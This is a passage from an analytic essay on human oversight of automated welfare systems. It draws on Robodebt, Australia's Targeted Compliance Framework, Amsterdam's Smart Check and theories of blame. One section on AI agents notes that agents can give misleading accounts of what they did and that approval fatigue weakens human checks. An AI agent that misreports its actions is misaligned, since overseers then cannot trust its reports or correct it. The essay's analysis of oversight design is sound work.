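The government's best argument is about scale. Its counsel told the court that the system has around 15 million people on it and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. That would surely be true if officials had to examine every case every month, but examining only the appeals is a smaller task. At six minutes each, a million appeals a month would take 100,000 hours, or about 625 full-time officials working 160 hours each. At 30 minutes each, they would take about 3,125 officials. That is a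 lot of staff for a grant of R370, though better databases would presumably reduce the number of appeals. A government could reasonably decide that it can't afford them, but it would then have to stop describing the appeal as a remedy for database errors.

### How long is a real check?

The same arithmetic applies to the example, but one office can manage the workload. Suppose a proper check of a file takes 30 minutes. The examiner opens the wage record, notes the period it covers, reads the adviser's note, asks the claimant or employer for any missing document, and writes a finding. The 150 files from the triage officer would take 75 hours, nearly half of one full-time examiner's month.

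Now suppose the agency allows six minutes per file, about what Croydon's visa officers had for a Green application. The examiner then has 15 hours for all 150 files. In six minutes, the examiner can read the reason for the flag and glance at the record behind it. That will sometimes settle the matter, if the termination letter is already in the file and its date is clear, but it doesn't leave time to find anything that takes a phone call.

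With 15 hours, the examiner has two options.

- Spend six minutes on every file. All 150 leave the queue with a signature, and the agency's statistics show a 100% review rate. Nobody can say how many of the roughly 68 wrong flags among them got through.
- Check 30 files properly and leave 120. If the examiner takes these from the disputed cases, of which 60% are justified, they will include about 18 wrong flags. The other 120 files stay in the queue, where payments continue, and the backlog grows every month.

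Managers will tend to prefer the first option because it looks like a finished job. The second is more honest and probably more useful, because the people who set the budget can see a growing backlog, while signed files from shallow checks hide the shortage of examiner time. Its drawback is that some people in the queue are receiving money they aren't entitled to. Checking all 1,000 of the month's flags for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or a little over three full-time examiners. An agency that finds this too expensive should say so rather than give one examiner 15 hours and call the result human review.

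### What a signature on the file is worth

An examiner who had the records and half an hour to read them can give reasons for a finding. For example, they can say that the wages date from the last quarter of the previous year, that the termination letter shows the job ended on 3 March, and that the claimant's present income is therefore below the limit. A tribunal can test each of these reasons. The examiner can also fairly be asked to explain any error they could have caught from the file, such as one caused by not reading a termination letter they had open.

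The same signature means much less if the examiner has only six minutes or can't see the letter. The examiner can be held responsible for how they used the six minutes, and for claiming to have checked something they hadn't. They can't fairly be blamed for missing what a longer look would have found, unless they never told anyone that the time was too short. The manager who set the time limit should explain those misses. An official who sees only the software's output before signing can truthfully report only what that output was.

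It helps if the file records what the examiner opened and for how long. Such a log could easily become a way to hurry staff, and it doesn't prove that the examiner read what they opened. But without it, a careful review leaves the same record as a careless one, as with IPIC's acceptances, and careful examiners lose their best defence.

A good inspection may also teach the examiner something they cannot act on. After finding the same stale wage data behind dozens of flags, the examiner has good reason to think it also caused many of the roughly 132 wrong flags that the triage officer never moved. Those claimants are still on the 14-day countdown, and the examiner cannot stop it if their findings are only advisory.

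## What does the power to suspend or reverse the process contribute?

Unlike the examiner, the senior owner can stop the countdown. The agency might say this person can "switch the system off". That phrase covers four different powers, and an official may have one without the others.

### Pausing and undoing

| Power | In the example | What might set it off | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
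| Pause one case | Stop the countdown for the caller whose job ended | A dispute in the adviser's log | A screen that lets an official do it before day 14 |
| Pause the whole system | Let no payment stop on day 14 until further notice | A run of similar disputes, a bad sample, legal advice | Another way to run the service in the meantime |
| Undo one decision | Restore one claimant's payment, with arrears | A successful appeal | Authority to spend the money |
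| Undo a class of decisions | Repay everyone who lost money because of an outdated wage record | A finding that a rule or data source was wrong | Records of the rule and data behind each stop |

An appeal tribunal can usually reverse only the decision under appeal. After it restores one claimant's payment, the software can still make the same mistake about someone else.

All four powers need a trigger, an event that obliges somebody to decide. The agency in the example could agree that after 30 justified disputes about ended jobs in one month, staff will ask the senior owner within two days to decide whether to halt the process. Without such a rule, each warning is just one more message in the owner's inbox. The powers also need a named holder. Otherwise the IT manager may have the password without the right to use it, and the owner who has that right may not know how the switch works.

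The owner must be able to halt the process despite pressure over money. Each week of a halt lets another 200 people keep money they aren't entitled to, a cost the finance ministry will notice quickly. The halt also protects 50 people a week from wrongly losing their income, but they are scattered and much easier to overlook. If the owner needs permission from the minister who promised the savings, the owner can only request a halt.

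If the software only stops payments, an agency can switch it off and keep paying people. If it also makes the payments, a halt could leave everybody without money, which is roughly what the South African government feared when it warned of administrative paralysis. An agency can avoid much of this risk by separating the two functions, so that it can switch off only the part that stops payments.

This section is about people's power to suspend an automated system, not the system's power to suspend payments. In Australia, a job seeker who misses a requirement can have their payment withheld until they contact their employment services provider or a government contact centre, as the welfare advocacy body ACOSS (2024) explains. The payment then resumes with full back pay. Australia was slow to use the power to suspend the software itself in two large welfare systems.

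### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) sought to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked. The software spread a person's income for a tax year evenly over 26 fortnights, then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

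Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. They truthfully reported no wages while on benefits. The software would average their earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that they had failed to report that amount in every fortnight of the claim. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips that could be years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

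Officials had legal advice to that effect before the scheme began. According to the legal magazine LSJ, DHS described the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 that did not identify the law as an obstacle. In October, DHS told the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, about the idea. DSS sought legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS at the time.

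In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme as one of 51 social services proposals for the budget. The paper it considered mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for payment integrity, knew about both and was central to the paper's wording. The ministers could have refused the proposal, but the paper left out the main reason to do so.

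DHS paused the scheme once, in January 2017, to fix problems that recipients had experienced during the rollout. By the end of 2016, the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, including suggestions that averaging might be unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining the scheme at the time of the pause. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. DSS later handed over that advice with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. It also found that the accompanying explanation falsely suggested that DHS had since changed how it would use averaging.

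According to the anti-corruption body, the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The Canberra Times describes the Royal Commission's criticism slightly differently, saying that the Ombudsman's report left out the concerns about legality and so lent the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". A pause is supposed to give people time to find out whether the process is sound, but DHS restarted the scheme with the question of its legality unresolved.

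More warnings followed. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, points out that members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each ruling undid only one person's debt and left the scheme in place. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that DSS lawyers asked for advice to justify averaging in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. In 2018 the head of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer.

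The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, records that the government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The announcement came five years after DSS first received advice against averaging.

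The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, blamed the scheme's long life on haste, a lack of interest in whether it was legal, and public servants' eagerness to please ministers looking for savings. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface in which Holmes also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the missing legal basis from coming to light. The savings probably mattered a good deal, because once a government has counted them in its budget, an official who proposes to stop the scheme is also proposing to find that money elsewhere.

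The government eventually cancelled every demand based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected, which it estimated in 2020 at A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. Refunds could not undo all the harm. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the inquiry's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

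The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015, and that Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation can't be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

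Both adverse findings concern misleading other people. The investigation covered only possible corruption at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so it did not settle who should have stopped the scheme or when.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's next case, the Targeted Compliance Framework, is in some ways more useful, because the head of a department clearly had the power to halt it and eventually used that power. Under the framework, which began in 2018, job seekers must do things such as apply for jobs and attend appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their benefit cancelled, after which they have to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, while Services Australia, which pays benefits, imposes the financial penalties.

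In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the rule on cancelling payments for persistent failures. An official who found no reasonable excuse was no longer required to impose a penalty, and instead had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate for that person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither agency changed its software or procedures. An official still decided whether there was an excuse and recorded the failure, and the software then immediately cancelled the payment. This workflow had a human in the loop even in Baum and Laux's strict sense, but the human never made the decision that Parliament had added.

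The mistake began when DEWR's policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must", and described a meeting about it as "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes rather than change them, and Services Australia seems not to have pursued the matter. Later quality checks didn't find the error because both agencies assumed the automation was lawful.

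External lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The department's Secretary, its most senior official, paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. By then the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

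The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have halted the process as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought it should have acted well before July once it had the draft advice. That may be too lenient on DEWR for the first six months. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, there were about eight a week, and roughly 350 followed the first warning. A temporary pause would have let DEWR wait for its lawyers without making job seekers bear the risk. Judging by the compensation people later received, it would have cost the government around A$12,000 a week.

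Even after the Secretary decided on the pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related rule. DEWR made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning that a further failure could lead to cancellation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The published guidelines for employment services providers didn't mention the pause until June.

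DEWR first wrote to the affected people about compensation in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. By 1 December, 604 of the 964 had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR chose to repay only those who, in its judgement, would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. People who disagreed had to supply more information, and those who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to claim separately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because the agencies had made the error and some people were trying to document losses from three years earlier. DEWR's first letter didn't include the date of the cancellation.

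Of those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness, and these people are the least likely to win a dispute by post. One argument for checking each person is that public money shouldn't compensate those who would have lost the payment anyway, but paying everyone the missing four weeks first would have cost perhaps half a million dollars more.

Fixing the software was also slow. DEWR's IT staff found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty stage for too long, but the department did not release fixes for it and a similar error until August and September 2023. The fixes caused a new error that led to 99 wrong penalties. Repayment cannot reverse every effect of losing income. The Saturday Paper reported that ten people died after the system wrongly cut off their payments, though nobody has established whether losing the income contributed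 to their deaths.

DEWR extended the pause in stages, and by October 2025 it covered all reductions and cancellations for failing to meet these obligations. The automatic suspensions mostly continued. ACOSS complained in August 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people were having payments suspended each quarter. Notices of suspension were going out at more than five a minute, according to analysis reported in *Centrelink threatening payment suspensions at rate of five a minute* (Kelly, 2025). Back pay makes a suspension less harmful than a cancellation, but it may come too late to pay the rent.

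### Restarting in 2026

Whoever can halt a system normally also decides when it restarts, and that decision deserves as much scrutiny as the halt. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's current Secretary, Duggan, promised to resume each paused power only when satisfied that it would operate lawfully. According to DEWR, two of them resumed on 26 October. The department can again suspend payments to people who refuse work, and cancel a suspended payment if the person doesn't get back in touch within four weeks.

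The system also generally cancelled payments under the four-week rule too early between December 2020 and December 2025, as DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* acknowledges. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) counts more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause, far more than the 964. DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026.

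DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* argues that many of these people lost nothing, because a large majority of those who didn't get back in touch reported having a job three months later. That is a fair point about most of them, but it is little evidence about the others, who may have been too ill or too disorganised to reply and can't be identified from the overall figure.

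Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that DEWR gave an assurance that it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocacy groups on DEWR's reference group replied that it had not shown how the new process dealt with the unlawful decisions. The Secretary both sets the condition for restarting and judges whether DEWR has met it, so outsiders need to see the test results to assess that judgement.

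The rule behind the 964 cancellations is still paused, and DEWR expects to resume it in early 2027. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the government has funded human decision-makers who will first consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. The same 2022 law also required safeguards for job seekers using digital services, but these were still in draft in October 2026.

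### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam halted a welfare system much earlier. The city had developed Smart Check, a model that picked out benefit applications for closer investigation, and had tried hard to make it fair. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the city's 2023 pilot of the model on real applications. An early version had been biased against migrants. The corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped it after the pilot.

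The comparison with Robodebt makes Amsterdam look slightly better than it should, because a pilot is easy to stop. Amsterdam's caseworkers were still there to do the job, and no budget yet relied on the savings. But Robodebt also began as a pilot, and DHS expanded it. Amsterdam had decided to measure bias and accuracy before expanding, and was prepared to act on disappointing results even after spending a lot of money.

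### What delay costs

The number of people harmed before a halt depends on how fast the errors come and how long the agency takes to stop them:

wrongful stops = weekly rate × (weeks to detect + weeks to authorise + weeks to execute)

In the example, 50 people a week lose money they are entitled to. If the agency takes eight weeks to notice, three to get permission for a halt and one to carry it out, 50 × 12 = 600 people lose money before the process stops. If the agency later reverses 70% of these decisions, the other 180 people never get their money back.

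| | People wrongly stopped | Weeks of income missed by the time of the halt | People never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 3 + 1 weeks, 70% reversed | 600 | 3,600 | 180 |
| Detection takes 4 weeks | 400 | 1,600 | 120 |
| Permission takes 1 week | 500 | 2,500 | 150 |
| 90% reversed | 600 | 3,600 | 60 |

The middle column shows the total weeks of income people have missed. With a 12-week delay, those affected have missed an average of six weeks each. Halving the whole delay would halve both the number of people affected and the average time each goes without money, so the total would fall by three quarters. Better reversal improves the last column most, but all 600 people still had to manage without the money until it came back.

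Slow repayment also adds to the losses. Once the software has stopped, nobody new joins the 600, but those 600 people together lose another 600 weeks of income for every week the agency takes to restore their payments. An agency that stops the software and then spends eleven months designing a claims process has its priorities wrong.

The formula also holds only if the halt takes effect for everyone at once. If the IT unit turns off the data match but forgets to stop the countdowns already running, the roughly 100 wrongly flagged people inside the 14-day window lose their payments over the next fortnight, and the total rises to 700. The owner should therefore ask for a count of payments stopped on each day after the halt, because any number above zero means the halt hasn't worked.

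Authorisation is the easiest of the three delays to shorten, since it mostly consists of people waiting for one another. The agency could let the owner impose a two-week halt alone and require the minister's agreement only to extend it. Detection is usually the longest delay. Detecting the unlawful cancellations in Australia took about 17 months, and would have taken longer if lawyers hadn't come across them while working on something else.

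### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as databases and email to work towards a goal without a person directing each step. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five types and gives agents a type of their own. Hand-coded systems, which follow rules that a person wrote, are at the other end of its scale. Robodebt's averaging seems to belong there. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could work out what the software would do to a given person, yet the scheme ran for years.

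Agents are harder to oversee because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. If an agent asks permission for each step, people tire of the requests and start approving them without much thought. Long use may also erode the skills an overseer needs to step in. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and office software rather than benefit offices. However, the cases of the Polish clerks and Croydon's visa officers suggest that public officials are just as short of time.

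Government oversight is poorly arranged for this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Specialists in areas such as data protection could veto a project, but they became involved only at certain events, such as a new project or a new kind of data. Agencies generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. Six interviews, all with people recruited through a course on AI, can't show how common this is. But the Australian case fits the pattern, because a change in the law didn't prompt anyone to re-examine software that was already running.

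Suppose the example agency gives its flagged renewals to an agent. For each one, the agent looks up the wage record, emails the employer, updates the file, writes to the claimant, and stops the payment. It could process the month's 1,000 flags in one night. If it is wrong as often as the data match was, 200 people will have wrongly lost their payments by the time the office opens. The formula still holds, but the delay is now one night, so a senior owner who needs three weeks to authorise a halt would do so after the agent had processed every flag.

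People therefore need to intervene earlier, before the agent starts or before it takes particular steps. Some steps are harmless, such as misreading a wage record, because the agent can read it again. But it can't unsend an email to an employer, which may reveal that somebody claims benefits. The agency can restore a stopped payment but not a tenancy lost in the meantime. Deleting a record is perhaps the worst, because the agency may need it to find out whom to repay. A sensible agency would let the agent read and draft freely, require a person's decision before it stops a payment, and give it no means of deleting records.

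The agency can also limit how many payments the agent may stop, which is an example of the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe. If the limit is 25 a day, about five of those stops will be wrong. Someone who checks each day's stops the next morning can halt the agent after about five wrongful stops instead of 200. The limit only helps if somebody checks and the agent can't raise it.

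*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that an organisation specify, outside the agent's own program, when a person must step in, who that person is, what they may do, and how the request reaches them. The trigger might be a large financial effect or low confidence. The power to halt a process would then have a named holder and an agreed trigger, both of which DEWR's lacked for ten months. The paper only proposes a design, so it doesn't show that officials would use these powers well.

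They suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take those actions alone, which looks risky. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about approval fatigue, a long run of approvals may just mean that reviewers have stopped reading, and the agency would then remove the check after mistaking its failure for evidence of safety. Before relaxing a limit, the agency could slip known errors into the queue and see how many the reviewers catch.

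Halting an agent halfway can leave records that don't match what was done. A claimant's file may show that a payment has ended although it is still running, or a letter may have gone out about a decision that nobody carried out. Staff need to know how far each case got before they can take over. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary, because Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did. The payment system and the mail log are safer sources. Schmitz and colleagues add that many public bodies still run partly manual processes on old systems, where no complete log exists, and they recommend designing in a human fallback for such gaps.

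### What the holder can answer for

The finance ministry can fairly ask the senior owner to explain a halt, including its cost. If the owner stops the countdown for four weeks, 800 people keep money they weren't entitled to. The owner can reply that 200 others kept money they were entitled to, and that the agency can reopen the 800 cases later.

The owner also has to answer for failing to halt the process. This failure leaves little trace, because a decision to wait often consists of not replying to an email. A forum can reconstruct it and ask specific questions about the delay if it knows when the owner learned of the problem, when they could have learned of it, and when they acted. For the unlawful cancellations in Australia, the Ombudsman established that DEWR knew of a risk in September 2023, had strong grounds for concern in March 2024 and paused the process in July.

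Waiting for legal advice is a reasonable explanation for leaving the process running for a few days. After that, the owner should be able to say why it had to keep running while they waited, and who would bear the consequences if the advice was bad. Lack of authority is a good explanation only if the owner asked someone who had it, preferably in writing. The person who refused then has to explain why.

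An owner whom colleagues deceived has less to answer for. The ministers who approved Robodebt in 2015 had a paper that left out income averaging, and the people who wrote it bear more of the blame on that point. But being misled once doesn't excuse anyone for later ignoring years of tribunal rulings and press criticism. By then a minister or department head only had to ask whether the scheme was lawful and insist on seeing the legal advice.

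The owner never sees the files, so it would be unfair to blame them for each wrong flag. The owner is responsible for having a count of disputes, a working switch and records good enough to repay people. If the count in the eighth week shows 60 justified disputes and the owner decides to wait, they should record the reason and a date for looking again.

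## Who ends up answering when these powers are split between people?

Suppose the claimant whose job ended on 3 March loses the payment on day 14 after all and complains to an ombudsman, who asks all four members of staff what happened. The phone adviser took the call on the second day and wrote a good note, but it stayed in the phone system, so the triage officer never saw it. The case examiner never received the file, but had reported the same kind of old wage record in a dozen others, in findings that nobody had to act on. The senior owner had read in a monthly report that staff had checked every case in the review queue. All four are telling the truth, but the ombudsman still doesn't know who should answer for the lost payment.

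| Person | Could know | Could change | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone adviser | What callers say, and the reason on the screen | The note on the case | What they told the caller, and whether they wrote and sent a usable note |
| Triage officer | The reason for each flag, and any disputes that reach the triage screen | The path of up to 150 cases a month | Which cases they moved, and why they left a known dispute on the countdown |
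| Case examiner | The records in the files that arrive, as far as time allows | Their own written finding | Whether the finding follows from the records, and whether they reported a fault that kept recurring |
| Senior owner | Monthly totals, and anything else they ask for | The 14-day rule, the staffing, the limit on moves, and whether the process runs at all | The whole arrangement, including what the other three could not see or do |

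The gaps between these jobs can do more damage than poor work in any one of them. If the adviser's notes reach the triage officer, and the examiner has the 75 hours needed for 150 files, the agency clears about 68 of the month's 200 wrongly flagged people. If the notes don't arrive, the officer picks cases at random and sends the examiner only about 30 of the 200. If the examiner also has only 15 hours, enough for 30 proper checks, the agency clears about six people, leaves 24 in the queue and stops the payments of 170, even if everyone works as hard as in the first case.

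### Where the splits go wrong

A claimant who tells a powerless adviser about a mistake will usually think they have told the agency, so they may not appeal. The adviser is also the only official whose name the claimant knows, so any complaint will probably be about the adviser.

An agency embarrassed by such complaints might require the examiner's signature before any payment stops, which would end the automatic stop on day 14. But if the screen shows only "income above limit", the examiner has no grounds for refusing to sign any particular stop. They will sign 1,000 stops a month, 200 of them wrong, and each wrong decision will now have the examiner's name on it.

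People seem to feel less responsible when they have no choice. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but for some participants the software greyed out all but four, two or one. Those left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

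In the last round, however, every action crashed the drone. Participants with six options still felt more responsible than those with one, although neither group could have prevented the crash. An agency could probably produce a similar effect by putting a "return for checking" button next to "approve" without giving the examiner enough information to choose between them. The participants were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

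An examiner who has the evidence but can't reroute cases can see other people's mistakes without being able to correct them. The agency may have had a good reason for this split, since it shields the person who judges the facts from budget pressure. The agency could keep that separation and still let the examiner send a group of similar cases back to the triage officer with the countdown paused.

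The senior owner can stop everything but learns only what comes through the reporting system. A report that staff reviewed 100% of the queue is accurate, but it omits the 850 flagged cases that never entered the queue. Thompson's rule about ignorance applies to an owner who has never asked what callers are saying.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control over it.

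One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

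Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots reacted wrongly to a stall. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, the software in the example also works correctly, because it gives the staff 14 days.

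The human operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had established the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

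Most failures of benefit systems come to light slowly, as the Therac-25 accidents did. The Robodebt inquiry mostly blamed senior people, though it took years. An examiner is probably at more risk of blame after a single shocking case, such as an eviction, when a reporter obtains a file with one signature on it. Elish's examples can't show how common this is, since she chose them to illustrate the idea, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. But those perceptions can influence official reports and, through them, who has to answer.

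### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight, and argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about systems that agencies shouldn't be using, and by shifting accountability from the leaders who chose a system and the vendors who built it to the staff who operate it.

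Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the chief said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The investigators did do a bad job, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

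Agency officials can also take credit for an algorithm's strengths while using human review to shift blame for its faults onto staff. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Green acknowledges the Allegheny County study, in which hotline workers overrode many wrong scores, and much of the evidence for the claim comes from people who had no way to check the facts they were given. The argument also covers only human judgement of a particular output when the algorithm produces it, so it is a strong objection to a required signature but hardly an objection to a phone line or the power to halt a system. But Green's point about blame would hold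 even if the overseers were excellent. Green says they would make it harder to hold leaders to account for adopting an unjust system, because the leaders could point to the quality control.

### Testing Green's alternative

Green wants to replace this reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to adopt for important decisions. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people would oversee the algorithm, the agency would test whether they can do so, first with members of the public and then with staff like its own, and plan how to monitor them afterwards. Second, the agency would publish its report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected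 body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure, which requires the city council to approve surveillance technology.

This would help in the example, because the agency would have to test whether an examiner with six minutes and a one-line reason can find wrong flags. It could do this in about a week by hiding known errors among real files. It would also have to publish the finding that one flag in five is wrong. The senior owner could still go ahead, but could hardly blame the examiner later for missing errors that the test had shown examiners would miss.

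Green's plan would have had mixed results in the Australian cases. A published justification for Robodebt would have had to describe income averaging, and at least one welfare lawyer would surely have objected. But officials would have written that justification, just as they wrote the Cabinet paper that left averaging out. Approval in advance would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations that affected the 964 people, because Parliament changed the law four years after the system began. Green's plan includes monitoring after adoption, but mostly of how staff use the algorithm. It would need to require a new review whenever the law or the data changes.

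An agency leader who can no longer blame the examiner may instead use the council's vote for the system as an excuse. The council also can't help the claimant who rings on the second day. Institutional oversight is a good way to decide whether a system should run and who answers for that choice, but agencies still need people who can fix individual cases.

### Why name anyone at all?

One reply to Elish and Green is that somebody has to answer for a decision, and an ombudsman can question an examiner but not a data match. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a human in the loop assures people that someone would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't be held accountable in the same way.

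The incentive works only on things the person can affect. If the agency disciplined advisers whenever a caller wrongly lost a payment, advisers would write very defensive notes and just as many payments would be wrongly stopped. If it held the senior owner to account for the delay between the first disputes and a halt, that delay might well get shorter. So this reply is a good reason to name people, as long as each person's duties match their powers.

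Organisations may have reasons not to make the people who hold these powers answer for the decisions. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, distinguishes human overseers who serve as final decision-makers, system operators, and inputs to a supply chain. Goldenfein argues that rules requiring an overseer, whatever their other aims, also give managers a tool for distributing accountability and liability. An agency that must have an overseer can choose which post takes on the role, and a junior post is cheaper.

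### A formal analysis of human involvement

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute, to describe how much a human contributes. They model the software as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, query an outside source (the "oracle", here a person) and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option of halting the program doesn't count.

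| Set-up | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only let the program finish or halt it | Total function | An examiner who can sign a stop or refuse to |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction | A reviewer who decides a rerouted case |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without a fixed limit | Turing reduction | Software that asks whether the job has ended, then whether a deposit was wages, and so on |

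Baum and Laux would call the signing examiner a gate, since nothing happens without the examiner's signature. In this scheme the examiner is only a trivial monitor, because they can block the decision but can't change it. Both descriptions are correct, but an agency that quotes only the first makes the role sound more powerful than it is.

Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They apply these categories to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept misclassifying her and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories, yet legal liability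 fell on the driver.

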